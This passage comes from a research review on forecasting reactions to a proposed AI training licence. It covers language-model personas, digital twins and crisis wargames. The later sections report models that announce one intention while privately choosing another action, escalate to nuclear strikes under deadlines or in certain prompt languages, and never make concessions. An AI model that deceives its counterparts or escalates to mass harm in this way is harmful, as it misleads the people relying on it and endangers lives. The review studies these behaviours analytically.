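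Another forecasting experiment suggests that conversation might help when the models differ. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. Error fell by about 4% when the three were different models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the same information, but it did not fall when they were copies of one model.

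Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, varied the evidence between agents instead. Suppose each agent's error is a weighted sum of an error from shared documents, with weight ρ, and an independent error from its private documents, with weight 1 − ρ. If the two errors have the same variance, the correlation between two agents' errors is ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²). When the agents share all their documents (ρ = 1), the correlation is 1 and averaging their forecasts cancels none of the error. When the weights are equal (ρ = 0.5), the correlation falls to 0.5.

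Their system gives each agent some documents that no other agent has, and lets agents share the ones they cite. Its error was 13% lower than the best alternative's on one set of questions from a prediction market and 18% lower on a second set. The second set is the fairer test because the researchers had tuned part of the system on the first. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all agents read the same documents.

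That describes the main PolicyCast conversations, in which copies of one model read the same short summary. In a small pilot, Le and colleagues instead showed each actor only the clause that applied to it. After the agents talked, balanced accuracy on impact rose from 0.59 to 0.63, with three corrections and no new errors among 74 predictions. The agents also had to give reasons in this version, so the private clauses may not have caused the improvement. For the licence, the most important private evidence is probably how much relocation would actually cost the developer, which a drafter usually doesn't know.

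### Suggestions and instructions

Agents in PolicyCast could also propose joint actions to one another, and these proposals changed what the agents did. To find out why, the researchers took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a proposal and restarted the agent from the same point with a different message. Another model judged whether the agent adopted the proposed action, without knowing which message the agent had received.

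| Message to the agent | Adopted the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% (7 of 121) |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% (43 of 121) |
| The action named as an option, without a pitch | 40.5% (49 of 121) |

The pitch increased adoption sixfold, but merely naming the action worked at least as well, so the pitch's arguments added no detectable benefit. The 95% interval for the effect of the pitch relative to naming the action is −12.8 to +2.5 percentage points.

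This is a serious problem for any game about the licence that uses similar models. If the briefing or a message from another agent includes the option to relocate, relocation may become several times more common for that reason alone. The drafter could measure the effect by running the game with and without the mention. The percentages would not transfer, because all 121 cases involved proposals that an agent had already accepted once.

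Instructions had an even larger effect in simulations of the American controls on semiconductor exports to China, announced in October 2022. In the default run, DeepSeek-V3's agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did, and 23 of those included both governments. Each figure comes from a single run, but the change is too large to dismiss as noise. Reporting the 37 US-Chinese coalitions without mentioning the instruction would mislead readers, because the instruction produced them.

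In three other runs on the export controls, each with ten rounds of discussion, no actor changed its recorded stance. One model's agents announced 13 changes in their written summaries, but 12 of these only restated support for expanding the controls, so the summaries alone would give a false impression of movement.

A simulation can predict a plausible partnership but get its structure wrong. For a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other. The real companies instead made separate commitments to the programme, $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

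### Whether PolicyCast contradicts Green

Green and Armstrong found that acting out a conflict predicted its outcome far better than thinking through every party's position. Using actor agents resembles acting out the conflict, and using a joint prompt resembles thinking it through, so PolicyCast's result seems to be the opposite of theirs.

The two studies predict different things, however. Green's outcomes were decisions, such as a strike or a pay deal, and most of them came out of bargaining. In the impact task, whether a subsidy for computing benefits chipmakers depends mostly on the subsidy, not on what chipmakers say. Armstrong's argument for role-play concerns long chains of moves and replies, which the impact task doesn't have. Whether a policy passes does depend on bargaining, but the only multi-agent result for that task is the contaminated one.

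For the same reason, PolicyCast provides little information about how a developer would react to a licence. The licence might harm a large developer by adding costs or benefit it by keeping out smaller rivals, and a developer that expects harm could still comply, lobby or leave. Le and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write a public response for each type of actor, but they didn't check those responses against what the actors did. When they had another model infer benefit or harm from the responses, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.56 for asking directly.

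The players were also very different. Green's players were separate people with time to negotiate. The three models in the main PolicyCast comparison are two or more years old, and GPT-3.5's stated training data ends in 2021. Current models might play the roles far better, but they might also give better direct forecasts, so it's unclear which method would do better with them.

A fairer comparison would use an undecided negotiation, such as one over the compute threshold in a bill. One group of current models would answer a joint prompt that included past cases, another would play the negotiators with different private briefings, and people would play the same roles. Neither Green nor Le and colleagues ran such a test. For now, a drafter has good reason to use a single prompt with precedents to predict whom the licence would help or hurt. Green's experiments with people are still the more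 relevant evidence for predicting the outcome of a negotiation between two parties.

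## Whether a stand-in decides as the real actor would

Green's role-players were mostly students, yet they often reached the same outcomes as the union negotiators, executives and ministers they represented. This is only indirect evidence that each player decided as the real person would, because a group can reach the right outcome even if its members choose differently. Researchers who compared individual decisions find that students and ordinary citizens often react to a change in a situation much as officials do, but may start from a very different position. Language models give the average person's answer fairly well, but they miss most of what makes one person's answer differ from the average unless they have information closely related to the question.

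### Officials, students and the public

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same counterterrorism decision to a group of military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended acting. Students were also more inclined to look for the best option, and officers to settle for one that was good enough. Mintz and colleagues conclude that students make misleading stand-ins for national security officials, though they might represent the public.

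A much larger comparison seems to contradict this. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and on ordinary citizens. Each experiment varied something about a scenario and measured how much people's answers changed. After a correction for testing many effects at once, only 19 of the 162 effects (12%) differed significantly between elites and citizens.

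The two findings are compatible because Mintz and colleagues compared what people chose, while Kertzer compared how much a change in the scenario shifted their choices. Suppose news of an AI accident raises support for a training licence from 60% to 75% among officials and from 30% to 45% among students. The effect is 15 points in both groups, but only among officials does a majority support the licence, with or without the news. Students' answers could therefore help a drafter compare two versions of a clause and still be wrong about whether either would pass.

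Kertzer's 12% is probably too low. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of the experiments had little effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a change will look alike. After they removed placebo tests and similar cases and pooled near-duplicates, the share of significant differences rose to 23%. Elites differed from citizens on 43% of the 28 remaining effects that were significant among citizens, and on 63% of the 30 that were significant among elites. These last two figures probably exaggerate the gap, because many of the elite samples were small and selecting effects that were large among elites also selects some that were large by luck.

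Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of elites and citizens who had seen the unaltered scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups. Because this correlation is calculated across questions, it will be high whenever both groups prefer the same proposals, even if elites are 20 points more favourable to every one of them.

Part of the difference comes from officials' backgrounds rather than their office. In foreign policy surveys between 1975 and 2018, Kertzer found correlations between leaders and the public of 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. Adjusting for demographic characteristics raised the range to 0.76 to 0.90. Someone running a licence game could therefore match real officials more closely, and fairly cheaply, by recruiting players of similar age and education.

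Stand-ins don't face the pressures of the real job, however they are recruited. Bram, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Willingness was highest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts. A student playing a senator can be told that the election is close, but does not risk losing a seat.

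### Playing a foreign government

Someone playing a foreign government in a simulation may reason as their own government would. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. For example, an American playing the Chinese government might reject a large subsidy for departing AI developers because Congress would never pay for one.

Wargamers know that players can spoil a game. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which grew out of discussions between CNA and the US Naval War College about how professional games fail, lists the participants among ten elements of any game. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* describes how a professional guards against mirror-imaging. Its author led the enemy side with support from military and civilian intelligence experts, which few people drafting an AI bill have. Their job was to turn what they knew about the adversary's capabilities, doctrine and security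 interests into a campaign that the adversary might actually fight.

Researchers have rarely measured how often mirror-imaging spoils a forecast. Some players have done well, including Green's Iraq and Syria groups and the Americans who played North Vietnam in the Sigma games, but in those conflicts each side's main interest was fairly clear to an outsider. Mirror-imaging probably does more damage when a government's interest is unclear, as China's would be if an American licence both slowed China's rivals and set a precedent for restricting AI.

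Experts can also misjudge others by relying on stereotypes. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on a stereotype of the public and much less because they projected their own views onto it. Similarly, a campaigner who plays a frontier developer may make it greedier and more reckless than the real company, rather than make it think like a campaigner.

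### Choices without consequences

Even a perfectly chosen player is making a decision with no real consequences. The economists Steven Levitt and John List argue in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?* (2006) that people's choices depend on the money involved, who is watching, the context and how the researcher selected the participants. If a laboratory differs from real life in any of these respects, people may choose differently there.

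In a role-play about the licence, a player who moves a developer abroad doesn't lose the engineers who refuse to go, and doesn't have to explain the decision to investors. Threats have no consequences either, so a player may announce a relocation that a real company would only hint at. Rubel found that wargame players take more risks than commanders do, but the students in the counterterrorism experiment were more passive than the officers, so stand-ins need not always be bolder than the real actors.

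The officers in that experiment were also making a hypothetical choice, as participants do in many experiments that compare elites with citizens. These experiments can show whether students answer as officers do, but not whether officers would make the same choice in a real crisis.

### The average answer and the deviation from it

Language models allow a finer test, because researchers can question hundreds of real people, write a persona for each one, and compare every answer with the persona's. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) argue in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the usual scoring hides the fact that a model can get close to most people's answers simply by knowing the average answer to each question, which they call the item mean. They reviewed 52 studies that had used language models in place of people, and 35 had checked nothing beyond such averages.

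The method separates the average from everything else. Suppose three people rate their support for two proposals from 0 to 100, then rate them again a month later.

| | Public register of training runs | Training licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80, then 70 | 40, then 50 |
| Ben | 40, then 50 | 55, then 55 |
| Cleo | 60, then 60 | 25, then 15 |
| Average | 60, then 60 | 40, then 40 |

Ana's first answer about the register breaks down as follows:

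1. The average answer is 60, so Ana's deviation is +20.
2. Ana's two answers about the register average 75, which is 15 above the item mean. This +15 is stable signal. The other 5 points are noise, because they disappeared when Ana answered again.
3. Ana's two answers about the licence average 45, which is 5 above the item mean. Across both proposals, Ana is therefore 10 points more favourable than average. This is the person signal.
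4. The remaining 5 points of stable signal are specific to the register.

The total of 80 consists of 60 from the item mean, 10 from the person signal, 5 from the question-specific signal and 5 from noise.

Ben shows why the question-specific part is important. Ben is 15 points below average on the register and 15 points above it on the licence, so the person signal is zero. A persona describing Ben as neutral towards regulation would be accurate but would miss that Ben is the licence's strongest supporter.

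Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about Ana, Ben or Cleo and predicts 60 and 40 for everyone. On the first round of answers, the errors are 20, 0, 20, 15, 0 and 15 points, an average of 11.7. The forecaster still scores 88 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement.

Averaging only two answers per person leaves some noise, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part with a statistical model, using data from 2,057 Americans who had answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. The table gives each part's share of the variance in people's deviations (the average squared deviation). The last column shows how much of each part a language model recovered from personas based on people's answers to other questions.

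| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Question-specific signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | None can be |

The two kinds of signal add up to 61.2%, so most of the differences between people are stable enough to predict in principle. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part. The model did badly because it either lacked the relevant information or failed to use it, and the data don't show which.

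In this dataset and three others, predicting that each person would give the average human answer to a question was more accurate than using the model's personalised answers, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A drafter cannot calculate that average for an unpublished rule, because it requires other people's answers to the same question. The model's own estimate of the average is therefore more useful than this comparison suggests. Across 133 questions in one of the datasets, the model's average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages.

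Richer personas helped only a little. On those 133 questions, a model with an empty persona explained 0.1% of the variance in people's deviations. Demographic details raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of each person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A simple statistical model explained 9% using the same records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to each question.

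Fine-tuning on human answers made the simulation less faithful, although it looked more realistic. The spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variance that the model recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In a game about the licence, such a model might produce developers that disagree about as much as real companies do, but put each company on the wrong side.

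The most encouraging result is that the model did much better on questions about policy than on others. On ten questions that asked whether people supported particular policies, it recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variance, roughly a quarter of the available signal. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered 0.4 points, less than a hundredth of the signal. The personas included people's party and ideology, which predict their views on policy much better than their answers to a puzzle.

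### Digital twins

A persona that represents one real person in detail is often called a digital twin. Much of the data behind these results comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share news articles. To create each twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then asked the twin and the participant the same new questions.

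| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with an empty persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Persona with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The last column gives the correlation across people within each outcome, averaged over outcomes, so predicting the average answer for everyone doesn't raise it. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to about 4% of the variance between people. The twins could therefore rank people slightly better than chance, but a twin given hundreds of answers about someone came barely closer to that person's actual response than one given only their demographics.

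Twins were more useful for estimating averages. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give a similar error, so a drafter who can phone ten suitable people may learn as much about the typical view as from a large panel of twins.

The twins also made an error that resembles mirror-imaging. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no persona than to those of the people they represented. They were more favourable than those people to algorithmic hiring and to government regulation of fees, and they answered factual questions unrealistically well. If the same model played a developer that opposed a licence, it might drift towards its own milder view. Its extra knowledge may matter less there, since a company with lawyers and analysts is better informed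 than a survey respondent.

Familiar experiments made the twins look better than they were. The twins strongly tended to accept a default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the published result, which is another case of contamination.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that a simulation can reproduce an experiment's average effect without representing any of the individual participants. Randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the participants in each condition would leave the average effect unchanged but make every individual prediction worthless. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could match average effects while providing little information about who differed from the average. They also tried a study of partisan beliefs,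 where a person's party is directly relevant to the answers. In that study, newer models and richer personas improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would have to ask.

### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for individuals. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than most of this research uses.

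| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Persona with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this study became known for agents that predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. By that measure, the latest agents reach 92% (72.8 / 79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency the agents close. The best agents close 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or two-thirds, while predictions from demographics close about a twentieth.

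This result is far better than Ahn and colleagues'. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the relevance of the information probably explains more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and enough to infer the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The agents also reversed the drift towards the model's own opinions. Personas with only demographics agreed more often with a persona-free simulation than with the real person (75% against 61%), while the best agents agreed more often with the person (73% against 64%).

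The two-hour interviews and the surveys improved predictions of what participants would say, but not of what they would do with money. The participants also played five economic games for real payments, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants themselves differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. For the licence, this is a reason to trust a persona more on a developer's public position than on whether the developer would relocate.

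### Sounding like the actor

A persona can sound like someone without judging as they would. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AI twins of 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers. They had pairs of twins talk, then compared the twins' ratings of each other with the ratings the real people gave after meeting.

The twins' ratings from simulated conversations correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pairs liked each other, close to the 0.32 that the same model achieved from the real calls. The twins were much worse at standing in for one person. They identified which member of a pair had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of cases, barely better than chance. Training the twins to talk more like the people they represented lowered the correlation for pairs to between 0.00 and 0.13, depending on the training method.

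This study also offers some support for Armstrong's idea that the exchange itself adds information. In the first round, the correlation was 0.18 when a model read both personas and predicted the liking directly, and 0.23 when the twins talked. With 355 pairs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) pitted a model with ten years of one author's messages against the author's friends at impersonating the author. Judges who knew the author picked the model in seven of ten rounds, too few to rule out chance. Even a model that won every round might vote, bargain or invest differently from the person it imitated. Likewise, a simulated chief executive whose speeches sound authentic to people watching a game might decide differently from the real one.

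### One developer and the typical developer

For AI companies, the item mean is the typical developer's position on a clause. A company's tendency to be friendlier than its competitors to every proposal is something like a person signal, and its objection to one clause is question-specific.

A model playing a typical developer can probably predict that the industry would ask for a higher compute threshold. But someone drafting a bill may need to know whether one developer would break with the others and endorse it, which depends on how that developer differs from the typical one. For example, a persona that included only Anthropic's support for regulation would leave out its chief executive's opposition to a pause.

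Simulated developers would probably also agree with one another too much. The digital twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. If six simulated companies all opposed the licence, the drafter might conclude that the industry was united when the model had only given its idea of an AI company six times. Models make a similar mistake with politicians. In the European Parliament study, most of the errors for centre-left groups involved members who broke with their group.

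Results for anonymous survey respondents may not carry over to OpenAI and Anthropic, because much more is publicly known about these companies. Their executives write essays and testify to legislators, and journalists report on their disputes. Some of the evidence supports this view. Models predicted differences between individuals better on policy questions, and Park's agents did well when their interviews contained relevant facts. People's earlier answers were the best predictor in the survey data, and a developer that has commented on a state AI bill has already answered some of the questions a federal licence would raise. A company's position may also be less noisy than a person's, because several people usually have to approve it.

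The reply is weaker for a new kind of rule. The earlier answers that worked so well were to exactly the same question, and American developers have never had to respond to a federal training licence. The surveys were also only weeks apart. Between a bill's drafting and its passage, a developer might replace its chief executive or run short of money, and its old statements would then be out of date.

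Giving a model more documents about a company doesn't always help. Richer profiles sharply lowered one model's score in PolicyCast, and the larger models in the European Parliament study did slightly better with a short list of attributes than with a summary of each politician's Wikipedia page. Fine-tuning a model on one company's record isn't a practical alternative, because, as Le and colleagues found, single organisations appear in too few policies to train on. A developer's persona for the licence should therefore contain mainly what the developer said about similar clauses in earlier bills, and little about its history and mission.

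A former employee of the developer might make a better stand-in than any persona, since they would know which public objections the company cared about in private. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested how well human experts predict the ways one actor will differ from the average.

Before running a game, a drafter could test the stand-ins on a few proposed AI rules that developers commented on after the model's training ended. Each persona or former employee would predict one developer's position on every clause. The drafter would then subtract the average developer's real position on each clause from both the predicted and real positions, and check whether the differences match. Six developers and 20 clauses would give 120 comparisons. This would test only public positions, so a persona could pass and still be wrong about whether its developer would relocate.

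The drafter should also score each persona against the wrong company. If Anthropic's persona predicts Meta's positions as well as it predicts Anthropic's, it contains no useful information about Anthropic. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the simulated answers to other participants, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%, so even those weak personas contained some information about the people they simulated.

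## Language-model players and human players in the same crisis games

In a crisis game, a stand-in chooses a course of action and then deals with what follows, rather than answering one question at a time as in a survey. A few researchers have compared language models and people by having them play the same games. The models make many of the same choices as human teams in the first round, but fewer in the second. How readily they escalate can also change sharply with a deadline, a stated objective or the language of the prompt. None of these games concerns AI rules, and none had a real outcome to compare with.

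### Experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during an imagined confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. On the first move, the team recommended a response and decided how freely the Navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to decide how to respond. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game 80 times each. In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six advisers and reported the team's choices.

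The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of them, and the newer models matched on fewer, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the model chose the action at a rate not statistically significantly different from the experts' rate, which is a loose standard with only 48 human teams. If half the teams chose an action, a model's rate could be as much as 18 percentage points off and still count as a match.

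The models were better at showing which changes to the scenario mattered. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's posture. Only China's posture affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the crew's training also affected GPT-3.5's choices.

The simulated discussions were poor, with advisers making short statements and rarely disagreeing, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions still led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. The researchers chose the discussion length for their main comparison after seeing these results, so part of the match in aggressiveness may come from that choice.

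The teams' choices also did not differ significantly between runs where the prompt described every adviser as a strict pacifist and runs where it described them all as aggressive sociopaths. This suggests very low persona fidelity. If the same models had played a developer in a game about the training licence, describing the developer as hostile to regulation might have changed nothing. These models are now old, though, and using a separate agent for each adviser might have produced choices that fit the descriptions better.

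### Students and newer models over two rounds

In the Taiwan game, a team's first choice had no effect on the situation it faced next. In three of the four exercises used in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), players learned the results of the first round before choosing again. These three were about the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth, about an American wildfire, had only one round. Instructors had run all four with students in American policy and business programmes.

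Each student group played one actor, such as Japan or Amazon, and in every round chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

| Model | First round (63 decisions) | Second round (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
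| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that in the first round, but every second-round score was close to what random picking could achieve.

The real drop is probably smaller. The wildfire, where agreement was highest, had no second round, so it raised only the first-round scores. More importantly, a single prompt asked the models for every actor's choices in both rounds. The models therefore never saw the first-round results that the students were reacting to, and had no chance to show whether they would have reacted the same way.

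It is also unclear how high the scores could have gone. The number of decisions implies that only about one student group played each role, so there is no measure of how often two groups in the same role would have agreed. If two groups typically agree 55% of the time, Gemini's 54% is close to the best that a stand-in for students could score.

Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, economics and cooperation, and seldom as attempts to weaken an opponent. Simulated developers with the same habit might overlook that a licensing requirement would hurt smaller competitors, which is a reason for them to support it.

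### When the first move is wrong

Disagreement in later rounds is a serious problem for anyone forecasting a chain of reactions. Suppose a real developer responds to the licence bill by threatening to move its training abroad, while the simulated developer asks for a higher compute threshold. The simulated Senate negotiator then responds to a request the real developer never made. Even if the negotiator responds exactly as the real one would, the second-round forecast describes a situation that didn't occur.

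Such errors add up quickly. As a rough estimate from the best scores in the table, if a negotiation has two moves at 54% agreement and two at 33%, the chance of matching all four is 0.54² × 0.33², or about 3%. The chance of matching the final outcome is higher, because different paths can lead to the same deal, as may have happened in Green's role-plays. But the 3% figure is a good reason not to trust a simulation's detailed account of who does what in which order.

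A drafter can limit the damage by simulating one reply at a time. Once the real developer has responded to the bill, the drafter adds that response to the briefing and has the model predict only the next reply. The same change would improve Solopova and colleagues' test. If each model received the students' first-round results and chose only for the second round, any remaining disagreement with the students would come from the model's judgement, not from a different starting point.

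### A deadline and a change of language

Two other studies show how much a model's behavior can depend on details a designer might hardly notice. They had no human players, so they don't test whether models play as people do.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 played with restraint and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. On a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks full nuclear war, the median of its highest actions rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 escalated because restraint meant certain defeat once there was a deadline.

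Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. It reached that level twice, both times because a random accident built into the game replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. For a licence game, the lack of concessions is probably the more worrying result, because bargaining over a bill consists largely of concessions. Models may concede more readily over a compute threshold than in a nuclear crisis, but a designer whose simulated negotiation ends in deadlock should check whether the agents ever concede anything.

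The language of the prompt can affect a model's decision as much as a deadline can. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each version. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate.

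| Claude Sonnet 4.6's side is | Launches, English prompt | Launches, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Touchent suggests that language only sways models that already hesitate.

A follow-up test used the scenario in which Claude's side was winning. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With the same prompt and neither instruction, it had launched in 40%. Telling Claude to reason in English therefore more than doubled the rate, even though it would presumably have done so anyway.

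Someone simulating reactions to the licence might have the agent for China reason in Chinese to make it more realistic. Touchent didn't test Chinese, but the results suggest that any change in the agent's behaviour could come from the language rather than from its role as China. Running the American agents in Chinese as well would help separate the two effects.

### Whether models escalate by nature

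Researchers disagree about why models escalate in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so the training data doesn't include those discussions.

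League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games leads models to escalate. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let each side set its own aims. The models avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

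The other studies suggest that both sides are partly right. GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear weapons in Payne's open-ended games, yet it launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario, where the prompt said the leadership expected to win and this was the final round. Because the model was the same, the design of the games must explain much of the difference. But design can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did when both were already winning and had the same English prompt.

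A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also found effects of both kinds. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised that share for three of the eight. When a model received the same prompt five times with the options reordered, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion.

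The length of a game also affects how alarming its results look. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the model most willing to use nuclear weapons chose them in 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. That is well below Payne's 95%, but it shows how a rare choice can occur in many games when players have many chances to make it. Likewise, a report that a simulated developer relocated in most games means little without the number of turns in which it could have done so.

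*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) mainly compares two games that people played at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, but Lamparth and colleagues cite it for the claim that early American attempts to replace human wargamers with computer models led to more nuclear use. That claim seems to support the view that machines are more aggressive than people. In the mathematicians' game, a table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb as percentage losses of capital, population and forces. Its players used nuclear weapons several times, once in their opening moves. In the social scientists' game, regional experts and diplomats acted as governments, and a committee introduced unexpected events. The players never used a nuclear weapon in four games.

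Emery argues that realism made the second group feel responsible for the consequences. The players and rules also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison whether realism was the cause. But it shows that people can also escalate readily in an abstract game. Touchent's prompt was also abstract and never mentioned civilians. When Claude Sonnet still raised moral considerations in English while winning, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not.

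To settle the dispute, League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have a set objective and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. A drafter could run a similar test on the licence by telling the developer's agent to protect the company's profits in half the games and letting it set its own aims in the rest. If relocation were common only in the games with the profit instruction, much of the forecast would be coming from that instruction.

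### From players to governments

Even a model that perfectly matched the human players might not act like a government. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were advising an imaginary president, and the students in Solopova and colleagues' study had read short country profiles. Students and military officers can also choose very differently, as they did in the earlier counterterrorism experiment.

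Suppose a model agrees with student players on 54% of decisions, and the students agree with real governments on 60% (an invented figure). The model could then agree with governments on anywhere from 14% to 94% of decisions. The figure would be 14% if the model repeated all the students' mistakes and departed from them only where they were right, and 94% if it corrected every mistake. GPT-3.5's closer match with the experts is therefore no evidence that it would predict the US government's decisions better than GPT-4o.

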